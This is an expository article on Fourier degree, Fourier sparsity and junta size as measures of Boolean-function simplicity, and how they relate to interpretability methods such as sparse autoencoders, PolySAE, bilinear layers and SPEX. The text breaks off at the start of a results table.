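# Fourier degree, Fourier sparsity and junta size: three ways for a function to be simple

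## Features, interactions and three counts of simplicity

Fourier degree, Fourier sparsity and junta size measure how complicated a function is when each of its inputs can take only two values, such as on and off. The degree is the number of variables in the function's largest interaction, the sparsity is the number of interactions, and the junta size is the number of variables that affect the output. All three belong to the analysis of Boolean functions, a part of theoretical computer science used in circuit design, coding theory, machine learning and the study of voting rules. They also bear on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs from its internal activity. Researchers in that field would like to check a network's behavior by working through a list to the end, and each measure corresponds to a different list.

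The best-known statement of that ambition is in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), and it concerns listing a model's features. A feature is a property of the input or of the network's internal state, such as "this text is in German". In the mathematics below, it is a variable that is either on or off. The paper studied how small networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions in the internal state. This is called superposition, and it makes features hard to find because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated ones. The group wanted to undo superposition partly for safety. If researchers could "identify and enumerate over all features" of a model, they would have a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of its computation, so they could make claims about every feature in the model. Such claims might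 support the conclusion that a model lacks some type of circuit (a group of connected features that together carry out a computation), or reveal hazards that nobody had thought to test for. In a network without superposition whose features lined up with its neurons, researchers could list the features simply by going through the neurons.

A complete list of features would not show how the features combine, and thirty features already allow more than a billion on/off combinations. Elhage and colleagues recognized that a model that represents the world will also represent bad behavior in it, so the absence of a "deceptive behavior" feature is not quite the thing to look for. They thought it would be more useful to claim that such features take no part in certain circuits, which is a claim about combinations. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) accordingly described the work on superposition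 as a foundation for later work. The usual tool for listing features, the sparse autoencoder, also leaves out how they combine. It is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal state as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum of "star" and "coffee" is the same whether the text is about Starbucks or about a star and a coffee that happen to appear together, so the dictionary needs either a separate "Starbucks" entry or a term for the pair. *PolySAE* adds terms for pairs and triples, and the learned weights for these terms had almost no correlation with how often the features occur together (0.06, against 0.82 for the covariance of features in an ordinary sparse autoencoder). The extra terms therefore probably hold something other than co-occurrence statistics.

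### The Fourier expansion

To say exactly what "combine" means, let the variable xᵢ equal +1 when feature i is on and −1 when it is off. Once someone has chosen a way to measure a behavior, that behavior is a function f, which assigns a number to each of the 2ⁿ settings of n variables. The number could be a score, such as the probability the model gives to a particular next word. It could also be one of two verdicts, such as +1 for "refuses" and −1 for "complies". The Fourier expansion writes f as a weighted sum of products of variables:

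f(x) = Σ c(S) · x_S, summed over all sets S of variables, where x_S is the product of the variables in S.

The weight c(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. Squares never appear, because xᵢ² is always 1. An interaction is a set S with a nonzero coefficient, and its order is the number of variables in it. A constant term has order 0, and a single variable counts as an interaction of order 1, although everyday usage wouldn't call it an interaction. Each product x_S is a function called a parity, which equals +1 when an even number of the variables in S are −1, and −1 otherwise.

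Every function on n such variables has exactly one Fourier expansion. O'Donnell's (2021) standard textbook, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a short proof. For any input a, the product of the n factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 when x = a and 0 at every other input, since one wrong variable makes a factor vanish. Multiplying this product by f(a) and summing over all 2ⁿ choices of a gives a function that agrees with f everywhere. Expanding the brackets turns that sum into a weighted sum of the products x_S. The expansion is unique because the functions on 2ⁿ inputs form a vector space of dimension 2ⁿ, and the 2ⁿ products x_S span it, so they are a basis. Expanding the brackets also shows that the coefficient c(S) is the average of f(x) times x_S over all inputs, so it measures how closely the output follows the parity of S.

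Majority of three makes a good worked example. It outputs whichever value at least two of its three variables share. Its output agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on the two where x₂ and x₃ both oppose x₁, so the coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. By symmetry x₂ and x₃ get the same. For the pair x₁x₂ the contributions cancel. Where x₁ and x₂ agree, their product is +1 and the output is their common value, which is +1 as often as −1. Where they differ, their product is −1 and the output copies x₃, which is again +1 as often as −1. The other pairs vanish in the same way, and so does the constant, because the two outputs are equally common. The triple product x₁x₂x₃ agrees with the majority only on the two unanimous inputs and disagrees on the remaining six, which gives (2 − 6)/8 = −½. Hence

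majority(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The additive part alone would give 3/2 for three votes in favor and ½ for two against one. The last term, the triple product, corrects both to 1.

The degree of f is the order of its largest interaction, here 3. The Fourier sparsity is the number of nonzero coefficients, here 4. A variable is relevant if flipping it changes the output on at least one input, and the junta size is the number of relevant variables, here 3. A function with at most k relevant variables is called a k-junta, after the political term for a small group that holds all the power.

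### Parseval's identity and influence

Much of what makes the expansion useful comes from one fact about parities. Multiply the parity of S by the parity of T. Every variable in both sets appears squared and drops out, which leaves the parity of the variables that lie in exactly one of the two sets. If S and T differ, at least one variable remains, and a parity of one or more variables is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. It therefore averages to zero. So when one squares the Fourier expansion and averages over all inputs, every cross term disappears and only the squares survive:

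average of f(x)² = Σ c(S)².

This is Parseval's identity. The coefficient of the empty set is the average of f, so leaving its square out of the sum gives the variance. For majority of three, the four squared coefficients are ¼ each and add up to 1, as they must for any function with outputs ±1. Three quarters of the variance comes from single variables and one quarter from the triple.

The identity also implies that dropping terms from the expansion causes a mean squared error equal to the sum of their squared coefficients. The best approximation of order at most r keeps every term up to that order and drops the rest. For majority of three, the best additive model is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃), which accounts for exactly three quarters of the variance. Measuring this error matters in practice because the three counts ignore the size of nonzero coefficients. A coefficient of one billionth adds as much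 to the sparsity as a coefficient of ½, and hardly any coefficient of a trained network will be exactly zero. Claims about real networks are therefore nearly always about what remains after dropping small terms.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, used this accounting to measure how far the effects of features in language models depart from addition. For each prompt, they took the 16 most strongly active features from a sparse autoencoder. They removed various subsets of these from the model's internal state, held the rest of that state fixed, and recorded the effect on a chosen behavior, such as picking a verb that agrees with its subject. The response is a function of 16 on/off variables. If each variable is set by an independent fair coin flip, the share of the response's variance that no additive model can reproduce is the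 sum of the squared Fourier coefficients above order 1, divided by the variance. For the majority function of three variables, this share is one quarter. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets per prompt, fitting an additive model to 256 and testing it on the other 128.

The median share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behavior that they tried, though in many it was small. For subject–verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B it was about 0.02, so the separate effects of the features accounted for some 98 percent of the variance. Error from fitting to a finite sample makes the test score slightly too high, but control runs with a purely linear response gave zero, as they should. Adding the separate effects gave much worse predictions on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions, when they combined several steering directions, which are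 features used to push the model's behavior. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.59 for the additive model and rose to 0.78 with terms for pairs. The separate effects can therefore be anywhere from nearly enough to far from enough to predict the joint effect, so each case has to be measured.

Degree, sparsity and junta size depend on the choice of variables, so describing the same network with different features may give different counts. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature directions for subject–verb agreement with random rotations of them, which span the same part of the internal state, the non-additive share rose from 0.02 to 0.12.

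Influence does for single variables what Parseval's identity does for the whole function. The influence of xᵢ is the mean squared half-change of the output when xᵢ flips. If the outputs are +1 and −1, the half-change is always 0, +1 or −1, and the influence is just the probability that the flip changes the output. In the half-difference between f with xᵢ = +1 and f with xᵢ = −1, all terms without xᵢ cancel, while each term with xᵢ leaves its coefficient times the product of its other variables. Applying Parseval's identity to what is left gives

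influence of xᵢ = Σ c(S)², summed over the sets S that contain xᵢ.

In majority of three, x₁ appears in two terms, so its influence is ¼ + ¼ = ½. Direct counting gives the same value, because a voter decides the outcome exactly when the other two split, which happens half the time. Influence predates its use in computer science. O'Donnell traces it to the geneticist Penrose in 1946 and says the lawyer Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965. Banzhaf sued the board of Nassau County in New York after proving that its weighted voting system gave some towns zero influence.

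Those towns were irrelevant variables in the exact sense. A variable's influence is a sum of squares, which is zero only if every term is zero, so a variable has zero influence exactly when no interaction contains it. Wellens (2022), in *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures*, calls a variable relevant if changing it alone can change the output. Chiarelli, Hatami and Saks (2018), in *An Asymptotically Tight Bound on the Number of Relevant Variables*, call it relevant if it appears in a term with a nonzero coefficient. The influence formula shows that the two definitions are equivalent.

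### Functions on which the counts disagree

For majority of three the counts are all about the same size. Other familiar functions pull them apart.

| Function | Outputs | Degree | Sparsity | Junta size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | two values | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Average of n variables | real numbers | 1 | n | n |
| Parity of n variables | two values | n | 1 | n |
| AND of k variables | two values | k | 2ᵏ | k |

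The average (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n is its own Fourier expansion, with n coefficients of 1/n. No variable's effect depends on any other variable, so their joint behavior is about as simple as it can be, but all n variables are relevant. Each has an influence of only 1/n², or one in a million when n is 1,000, but a variable is relevant whenever its influence is above zero.

Parity is also its own Fourier expansion, which has a single term. Flipping any variable always changes the output, so all n influences equal 1, the largest value possible for a function with outputs +1 and −1. Knowing all the variables except one gives no information about the output. A model with only terms of order less than n reproduces none of parity's variance, and this includes additive models when n is at least 2.

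The AND of k variables outputs 1 when all of them are on and 0 otherwise. It equals the product of the k factors (1 + xᵢ)/2, and multiplying it out produces all 2ᵏ possible terms, each with coefficient 1/2ᵏ. The condition "all ten features are on" is easy to state, but its Fourier expansion has 1,024 equally large coefficients, and the ten single-variable terms hold only about 1 percent of the variance. The large number of terms is partly an effect of the +1/−1 convention. With variables that equal 0 or 1, the same AND is a single term, the product of the variables. Switching between the two conventions can greatly change the number of terms, but it doesn't change the degree or the junta size.

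The AND also shows a limit of averaging over inputs. An AND of twenty variables equals 1 on only about one setting in a million, so the constant function 0 approximates it with a mean squared error of about one in a million. But the constant function is wrong on the one combination that the AND detects. If that combination is the dangerous one, a small mean squared error, as computed with Parseval's identity, does not make the approximation safe.

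### Relations that hold for every function

Some dependencies between the counts need no assumption about the outputs. Suppose f is a k-junta. An irrelevant variable appears in no interaction, so every interaction is a subset of the k relevant variables. No such subset has more than k members, and there are 2ᵏ of them. Hence

degree ≤ k and sparsity ≤ 2ᵏ.

The AND of k variables reaches both bounds, so neither can be improved. A small junta size is a strong condition because it bounds both degree and sparsity, although the bound on sparsity grows quickly. A function with twenty relevant variables can have about a million interactions.

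In the other direction, suppose f has degree d and sparsity s. Every relevant variable belongs to at least one interaction. There are at most s interactions, and each contains at most d variables, so together they can mention no more than s·d different ones:

junta size ≤ s·d.

The bound is exact for the average, where it gives n·1, and for parity, where it gives 1·n. It is also exact for a sum such as x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆, which has three interactions of order 2 and six relevant variables. The bound can be very loose when interactions share variables. It gives 12 for majority of three, which has only 3 relevant variables, and 10,240 for the AND of ten variables.

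Neither degree nor sparsity alone bounds junta size. The average has degree 1 and parity has sparsity 1, yet either can have any number of relevant variables. Sparsity does not bound degree either, since parity's sparsity stays at 1 while its degree grows without limit. Low degree does bound sparsity once the number of variables is fixed, which limits the number of small sets, but with a thousand variables and degree 2 the bound is still 500,501. It follows from the two inequalities that a collection of functions has bounded junta size exactly when it has both bounded degree and bounded sparsity.

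### Three ways to hope for a finite list

Each count has advocates who think it could make a network's behavior enumerable. If interactions are of low order, one can check single features, then pairs, perhaps triples, and stop. If there are few interactions, their order hardly matters so long as some method can find them. If a behavior depends on only a handful of features, one can try every setting of those features and ignore the rest of the network. The average of a thousand variables can be handled by checking single features, but it has too many variables to try every setting. Parity over many variables suits only a search for a short list of interactions, and an AND of a few variables is awkward only for that search.

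How much these hopes differ depends on whether the function is two-valued. The average and the majority of three variables both count votes, but the majority outputs the winner instead of the score, which raises the degree from 1 to 3. More generally, Nisan and Szegedy proved that a two-valued function of low degree depends on only a few variables. A short list of interactions gives no such guarantee, because parity is also two-valued and is a single interaction among all its variables.

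A second source of disagreement is whether one wants to understand the network on a single input or on all of them. An AND of a thousand features depends on all of them, but on an input where the first feature is off, that feature alone determines the output. The measurements by Ma and colleagues also concern one prompt at a time. The 16 strongest features change from prompt to prompt, and a nearly additive response on each prompt does not limit how many features matter across all prompts.

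People also make different claims based on enumeration. "No feature outside this list affects the output" is about junta size, "no effect needs more than two features at once" is about degree, and "these forty interactions are all there are" is about sparsity. The claim Elhage and colleagues had in mind, that deceptive features take no part in certain circuits, is closest to a claim that particular variables have zero influence on particular outputs. It requires a complete list of features, which they expected to be very difficult to obtain for large models, but it doesn't limit how the remaining features interact.

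## The case for bounding the order of interactions

If no interaction in a network with n features involves more than d of them, then checking every set of up to d features will find all the interactions, and the number of sets to check is known in advance. A list of forty interactions would be much shorter than the list of sets to check, but without a limit on their order, the forty could be any of the 2ⁿ possible sets.

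A bound on degree also settles how the network behaves on combinations that nobody has tried. This is easiest to see in the AND expansion, which uses products of 0/1 variables and has the same degree as the Fourier expansion. With every feature off, all products are 0 and the output equals the constant term. Turning on feature i alone adds that feature's weight, so a second run gives its value. The weight of a pair then follows from four runs:

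a(i, j) = f(i and j on) − f(i on) − f(j on) + f(all off).

Repeating this for all sets of at most d features, from smallest to largest, gives every weight in the expansion, and therefore the output on all 2ⁿ inputs. With 100 features and degree 2, this takes 5,051 runs and determines the output on about 10³⁰ inputs.

All of this depends on the bound being true. An AND of three features outputs 0 whenever at most two features are on, so someone who assumed degree 2 would make all 5,051 runs, see only zeros and wrongly conclude that the output is always 0. Tests on small sets can't show that larger sets don't matter, so the bound has to come from the network's design or from measurements on larger combinations.

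Measurement error is a second difficulty. In the example with 100 features, the formula for the output with everything on multiplies the all-off run by 4,851, so an error of 0.001 in that run grows to nearly 5. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEX* that small errors in the output cause only small errors in the Fourier coefficients. Fitting a low-order Fourier expansion to randomly chosen inputs is therefore safer in practice.

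A set of n variables has roughly nᵈ/d! subsets of size d when n is much larger than d, so having ten times as many variables gives about 10ᵈ times as many subsets. The last row below is for a large dictionary from a sparse autoencoder.

| Variables | Pairs | Triples | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 75 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 8.25 trillion |
| 34 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 3.8 × 10³⁵ |

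### Scoring every set up to a chosen order

Interaction indices carry out this kind of search on one input at a time. The variables are parts of the input, such as the words of a movie review, and a word is off when a placeholder replaces it. Older attribution methods give each word a single score. In Kang and colleagues' example, "Her acting never fails to impress", these methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores and miss the double negative that makes the review positive.

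An index of order d gives a score to every set of up to d words. If the function has degree at most d, the standard indices agree, and each score is the set's weight in the AND expansion. They differ in how they handle interactions above order d. Shapley–Taylor divides the weight of each larger set equally among its subsets of size d. Faith-Shap finds the polynomial of order at most d that best fits the output over all maskings, with the most emphasis on maskings that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words. Faith-Banzhaf does the same with equal emphasis on every masking, which amounts to cutting off the Fourier expansion at order d and rewriting it in 0/1 variables.

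An AND of three words shows how much the choice matters when the bound fails. At order 2, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair of words a score of 1/3, while Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf give it 1/2. Each pair's weight in the AND expansion is 0, because turning on two words does nothing while the third is off. The scores are shares of the triple's effect, and the pair scores alone don't show that all three words have to be present.

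Exact scores generally require the output on all 2ⁿ maskings, which is about a million when n is 20. SHAP-IQ, a framework for estimating several of these indices, samples maskings instead, but it still has to handle every set up to the chosen order. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put SHAP-IQ's limit at about 20 variables, though the limit depends on the order and the estimator. Kang and colleagues could run fourth-order fits on texts of up to 15 words or sentences, third-order fits on up to 31, and second-order fits on up to 63. The two groups' own methods, SPEX and ProxySPEX, avoid scoring every set by assuming that few interactions are important.

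### Networks with a built-in bound

Some architectures guarantee a low degree, but an ordinary neural network layer may not. It computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to each sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. ReLU can produce interactions of any order. For example, if each z is 0 or 1, applying ReLU to z₁ + … + zₖ − (k − 1) gives the AND of all k features.

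A bilinear layer replaces the nonlinear function with a multiplication:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

Here W and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, so the layer's weights list all of its interactions. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) report in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that these layers perform competitively with standard ones. For any direction in the output, the pair weights form a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors can be used to write the output in that direction as a weighted sum of squares. Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors captured interpretable structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a paper on the same approach, reports that training with noise and a penalty on large weights made the features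 easier to interpret.

The degree bound of 2 holds whichever features a researcher chooses. If the layer's input is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by an on/off variable, then substituting this sum into g gives products of at most two of those variables. Sparsity and junta size depend on the choice of features, since a single product in one dictionary of features can become thousands of terms in another. Degree therefore has a considerable advantage when researchers are unsure that they have found the right features. But the bound of 2 covers only one layer, and feeding one bilinear layer into another doubles it.

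The order can also be a setting that users adjust. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes a safety monitor that computes a polynomial of a language model's neurons, with terms for single neurons, pairs and triples. Stopping after the pairs saves computation but loses some predictive power. The bound applies to the monitor, and the language model can have interactions of any order.

PolySAE, the sparse autoencoder with terms for pairs and triples, similarly bounds the order of interactions in its description of a network's internal state. Its encoder works like that of an ordinary sparse autoencoder and selects 64 of 16,384 features for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its decoder adds up a linear part, a quadratic part with products of two features and a cubic part with products of three. A separate vector for every pair would require 134 million vectors, so the decoder first combines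 the features into fewer weighted sums, for instance 64, and then squares or cubes these sums. Squaring a sum produces a product for every pair of features in it, and the weights in the sum determine the strength of each product. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, the quadratic and cubic parts add about 3 percent to the autoencoder's parameters.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary sparse autoencoders on four language models, using three ways of limiting the number of active features. They tested how well a single feature could sort texts by properties such as topic or language. On average, PolySAE's features scored about 8 points higher on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 100. The gain exceeded 10 points on GPT-2 Small but was only 0.7 to 4.7 points on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. The extra terms did not generally improve reconstruction of the internal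 state, and the error rose slightly in seven of the twelve comparisons. Their main benefit seems to be that single features become cleaner when combinations have their own terms.

The group found the near-zero correlation with co-occurrence mentioned earlier by comparing each pair's strength, calculated from the decoder's weights, with how often both features were active at the same token in a million web texts. They also tried steering GPT-2 Small by adding the directions of two features to its internal state. For example, adding "canada" and "oil" made it complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone". The intended word moved up the model's ranking in 230 of 324 cases. But the experiment added only the two linear directions, so it is more informative about the quality of the single features than about the pair terms.

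### How much low orders explain in trained models

Ordinary language models have no built-in bound on the order of interactions, so researchers have to measure how much of the variation in output comes from low orders. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, measured this exactly for prompts that list ten animals and then ask for a choice between the numbers 5 and 7. Each position in the list could hold one of two animals, which gives 1,024 lists. They ran all of them, recorded the log-odds of answering 5, and repeated the experiment with 16 sets of animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, single positions accounted for 87.3 percent of the variance, and adding pairs brought the total to 96.8 percent. The total for Llama-3.1-8B was 95.2 percent. A function with random values would have about 5 percent of its variance in these two orders.

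But the animals are irrelevant to the question, so the model had little need to combine them. Kang and colleagues used tasks in which the parts of the input do matter. They masked random words or sentences and fitted models of increasing order. The table gives the percentage of variance that each fit explained, with Boix-Adsera and Tessler's result in the first row and Kang and colleagues' below it.

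| Variables | Model | Order 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 animals in an irrelevant list | Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 97 | – | – |
| 16–31 words of a movie review | DistilBERT | 75 | 93 | 98 | – |
| 32–63 words of a passage, with a question that needs counting or sorting | Llama-3.2-3B | 29 | 53 | – | – |
| 8–15 sentences, with a question that needs several facts | Llama-3.2-3B | 38 | 63 | 77 | 84 |

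Low orders do well on sentiment but much worse on question answering. The last row fits a low bound least well. Each of its questions can be answered from at most three sentences, yet terms up to order 3 leave 23 percent of the variance unexplained, and adding terms of order 4 still leaves 16 percent. A shortage of data probably explains little of this, because Kang and colleagues sampled at least 16,000 maskings per text, and a text of 8 to 13 sentences has at most 8,192 distinct maskings. The order of a task is evidently a poor guide to the order of a model's response to it.

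Low-order terms can account for a high percentage of a function's variance and still give a prediction that is far off on one input, as with the AND of twenty variables. In the experiment with animals, 3.2 percent of the variance lay above order 2. From that percentage alone, the prediction could still be off by more than five standard deviations on one of the 1,024 lists.

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where pairwise interactions can't be enough. One prompt mentions a conference between January 13 and March 13, and asks for the month that ends an equally long period starting in May. The answer, July, is the third month plus the gap between the first two, wrapping from December to January when necessary. When the three months vary independently, knowing any two of them gives no information about the answer,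 much as knowing all but one of the variables gives no information about a parity.

They ran Llama-3.1-8B on all 1,728 combinations of three months. For each prompt wording, they split the internal state at the last token into parts that depend on single months, on pairs and on all three. The split is exact and extends the Fourier expansion's division by order to variables with more than two values. In the middle layers, the part for the first two months reflects the gap between them. From about layer 18 of 32, the three-way part carries the answer, and removing it there sharply reduced accuracy. The intact model had the right month among its top three guesses 85 percent of the time, and keeping only the three-way part and the average state gave better results.

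It takes a search through triples, rather than pairs, to find how the later layers represent the answer. The experiment is therefore evidence against a bound of 2 and is compatible with a bound of 3. But it couldn't have detected interactions among more than three months, since only three varied, and each additional month would multiply the number of prompts by twelve.

### Why training might favor low orders

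There is some reason to expect low orders to dominate even without a built-in bound. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) studied the sequence in which a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, learns interactions among words. They first built simplified transformers whose depth limits the interactions they can represent. A model with n layers reaches order 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so one, two and three layers reach orders 2, 3 and 5. They used these models to generate artificial versions of a collection of Wikipedia articles, each keeping only interactions up to a chosen order.

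They then trained a small standard transformer on the real articles and tested it on the artificial versions. For about the first 20 passes through the data, its error was similar on all of them. On the low-order versions the error leveled off after about 60 passes, but on the high-order version it kept falling. The transformer learned low-order interactions first and higher-order ones later, so the result supports a low-order approximation better than a strict bound.

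Theoretical work points in a similar direction, by way of sensitivity. The sensitivity of a two-valued function at an input is the number of variables whose flip would change the output there, and its average over all inputs is the sum of the variables' influences. Since each influence is a sum of squared coefficients over the sets that contain the variable,

average sensitivity = Σ |S| · c(S)²,

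where |S| is the number of variables in S. High-order coefficients are therefore expensive. If the outputs are +1 and −1 and the average sensitivity is 2, the squared coefficients of order 20 and above can add up to at most 2/20, or 10 percent of the total.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialized transformers are biased toward low sensitivity, and its experiments found the same bias after training. The proof concerns a slightly different property, which is that for long enough inputs, a random transformer almost surely has some input where no single flip changes the output. The function that returns the first symbol has degree 1 but no such input. The theory therefore predicts that transformers can't learn this function, yet they do learn it at practical input lengths.

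A second theoretical argument is about generalization, or performance on new data. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the gap between training error and test error that grows with the sparsity times the cube of the degree. Doubling the number of interactions doubles the bound, while doubling their order multiplies it by eight. The paper proposes that this explains why transformers struggle to learn high-degree functions that they can represent. But an upper bound doesn't prove that any particular high-degree function is hard to learn.

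Whether a bound works also depends on the data. *Boltzmann Attention* (2026) modifies attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, by including adjustable couplings between pairs and triples of tokens. The versions with triples predicted Shakespeare's text slightly worse than the version with pairs, though the gap shrank as the sequences got longer. But triples helped with matching nested brackets, so a bound that works for ordinary prose could fail on code or formal reasoning.

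### When the list is long

A correct bound on degree can still leave half a million pair terms, and nobody could learn much by reading them. Defenders of low degree can reply that a computer can go through them instead. To establish that no pair containing a given feature raises the probability of a harmful answer, one only needs a test that a program can apply to each pair.

The strength of this reply depends on how many sets must be tested. At a thousand tests per second, a program could check all sets of five among 100 variables in 21 hours. Among 1,000 variables, that would take about 260 years, and checking all pairs among 34 million features would take 18,000 years. Bilinear layers and PolySAE greatly reduce the computation each test needs, because the strength of a pair can be computed from the weights without running the network.

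Koromilas and colleagues carried out part of such a search on GPT-2 Small. Of the roughly 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most active features, 292,361, or about 0.6 percent, had more than negligible strength. The language model GPT-4o-mini then scored 70,000 pairs on how well each matched the combined concept that its two features suggest, and 8,550 of them, or 12 percent, scored above 0.9.

The first step shows that a program can discard most pairs before anyone has to interpret them. The second is weaker support for automation, because a language model may make sense of a combination that has no effect on behavior, or fail to make sense of one that has a large effect. Discarding weak pairs can also lose much of the function, because small coefficients add up. Fifty million Fourier coefficients of 0.0001 each have squares that sum to 0.5, half the total for a function with outputs +1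 and −1. If the same 0.6 percent of pairs survived in a dictionary of 34 million features, more than 3 trillion would remain.

The search is far smaller on a single token. PolySAE's 64 active features form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, and a program can easily check them all. But this search covers only one input at a time, like the per-prompt measurements by Ma and colleagues.

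## The case for a short list of interactions

A program can test thousands of pairs on every token, but a person trying to understand the result can read perhaps a hundred entries. If a hundred interactions produce nearly all of a network's output, that person can read them all, and it matters little whether an interaction involves two variables or six. A bound on order doesn't guarantee a list short enough to read, because it can still leave half a million pairs.

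Biologists have worked this way with the iterative random forest, an older method that extracts interactions from a collection of decision trees and keeps those that recur when it refits the trees to resampled data. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) describes its use on a heart disease with more than a billion candidate interactions among genes, too many for anyone to review. Cardiovascular biologists instead reviewed the top-ranked interactions, mixed with mid-ranked or random ones as a control, without knowing which were which.

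Finding a short list should also take relatively few runs of the network, at least in principle. There are 8.25 trillion sets of five among 1,000 variables, and identifying one of them takes about 43 yes-or-no answers, because 2⁴³ is about 8.8 trillion. Identifying a hundred would take about 4,300 answers. Thousands of runs could therefore be enough, if each run gives information about many sets at once.

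### How SPEX avoids trying every set

Like the fixed-order indices, SPEX explains a model's output on one input by masking some of the input's n parts, such as words. The function f is a real-valued score. For a sentiment classifier, it is the score for "positive", and for a model that writes answers, it measures how likely the model is to give its original answer after the masking.

SPEX assigns each word a random subset of the same eight control bits. It keeps a word in the text if an odd number of that word's bits equal 1, and masks it otherwise. The 256 settings of the bits give 256 masked versions of the text.

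A Fourier transform of 256 outputs yields only 256 numbers, while f has 2ⁿ coefficients, so each number has to be a sum of many coefficients. Majority of three shows how they come to be added together. Suppose x₃ always copies x₁. Then the term x₃ becomes x₁, and x₁x₂x₃ becomes x₂ because x₁² = 1. The expansion turns into

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₁) − ½x₂ = x₁.

The coefficients of x₁ and x₃ add up to 1, and those of x₂ and x₁x₂x₃ cancel. In SPEX, the coefficients fall into 256 such sums, called bins.

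Sparsity helps because, if only a hundred coefficients are large, many of them will have a bin to themselves. If bins were assigned independently at random, the chance that any given large coefficient shares its bin with no other would be (255/256)⁹⁹, or about 68 percent. SPEX uses three separate random assignments of control bits, which raises the chance of being alone at least once to about 97 percent.

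The other coefficients don't have to be exactly zero. Kang and colleagues call a function sparse if most of its coefficients are close to zero, but the small ones in a bin must add up to much less than the large one. Suppose f has variance 1 and the small coefficients hold 30 percent of it. Each bin then gets about 0.3/256 of variance, which gives a typical error of 0.034. A coefficient below that level is hard to detect. If a function spreads its variance evenly over many thousands of interactions, SPEX will find none of them.

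A bin with one large coefficient gives the coefficient's approximate size but not the set it belongs to. To identify the set, SPEX runs the 256 masks again with certain words flipped, which Kang and colleagues call a shift. Each flipped word returns where it was masked and disappears where it was present. Flipping a variable reverses the sign of every product that contains it. If a shift flips only the word "never", the bin changes sign exactly when "never" is part of the interaction. Flipping one word at a time would identify the whole set but would take 1,000 shifts for 1,000 words. A shift can also flip a group of words, which shows whether the interaction contains an odd or even number of them.

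If the interaction is small, a few dozen well-chosen groups are enough to identify it. The problem is the same as correcting errors in a transmitted message. The receiver checks whether certain groups of bits have odd or even sums, then uses the failed checks to work out which few bits were flipped. In SPEX, the words in the interaction correspond to the flipped bits. Kang and colleagues take their groups from a BCH code, a well-studied kind of error-correcting code, and decode it with the standard Berlekamp–Massey algorithm. A BCH code that corrects t errors among n bits needs about t·log₂ n checks.

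They set t to 5. This allowance has to cover both the members of the interaction and any signs reversed by the small coefficients. An interaction of three words leaves room for two wrong signs, and an interaction of five leaves room for none, although SPEX recovers some further cases by trying alternatives for the least certain signs. So the search for a short list also has an approximate limit on order. But for 1,000 words, raising that limit from order 5 to order 6 adds at most 11 shifts, whereas it multiplies the number of sets in an exhaustive search by 166.

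The last step deals with bins that contain several large coefficients. Once SPEX has decoded a set from a bin, it checks that the set belongs there, estimates its coefficient, and subtracts the estimate from the matching bins of all three assignments. A bin that held two large coefficients may then hold only one, which SPEX can decode in the next round. It stops when a round finds nothing new. This is a form of message passing, because estimates go back and forth between bins and coefficients.

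The number of model calls follows from these settings. A BCH code's length is one less than a power of two, and it has to hold both the words and the checks. For 1,000 words the smallest suitable length is 2,047 = 2¹¹ − 1, which means 5 × 11 = 55 checks. With the unshifted masks, that makes 56 versions of each set of 256, and there are three sets:

3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 calls.

This is less than a tenth of the number of pairs. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the total computation for s interactions of order at most d grows roughly as s·d·n, compared with nᵈ for methods that go through every set. With s = 100, d = 5 and n = 1,000, s·d·n is 500,000 and nᵈ is 10¹⁵. Kang and colleagues left the theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work, so the formula describes its running time but doesn't guarantee that it finds every large interaction.

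### How much of the output the lists explain

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on the same tasks and models as their low-order fits. They used DistilBERT, a small classifier, on 160 movie reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B on 100 questions each from DROP (counting or sorting) and HotpotQA (combining several facts). They measured faithfulness, the share of the output's variance that an explanation reproduces, on 10,000 new random masks per text.

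The table compares SPEX with the better of two additive methods, LIME and the Banzhaf value. Where Kang and colleagues could compute any of the fixed-order indices described earlier, the table also includes the best of them.

| Text | Interactions found | SPEX | Best additive | Best fixed-order |
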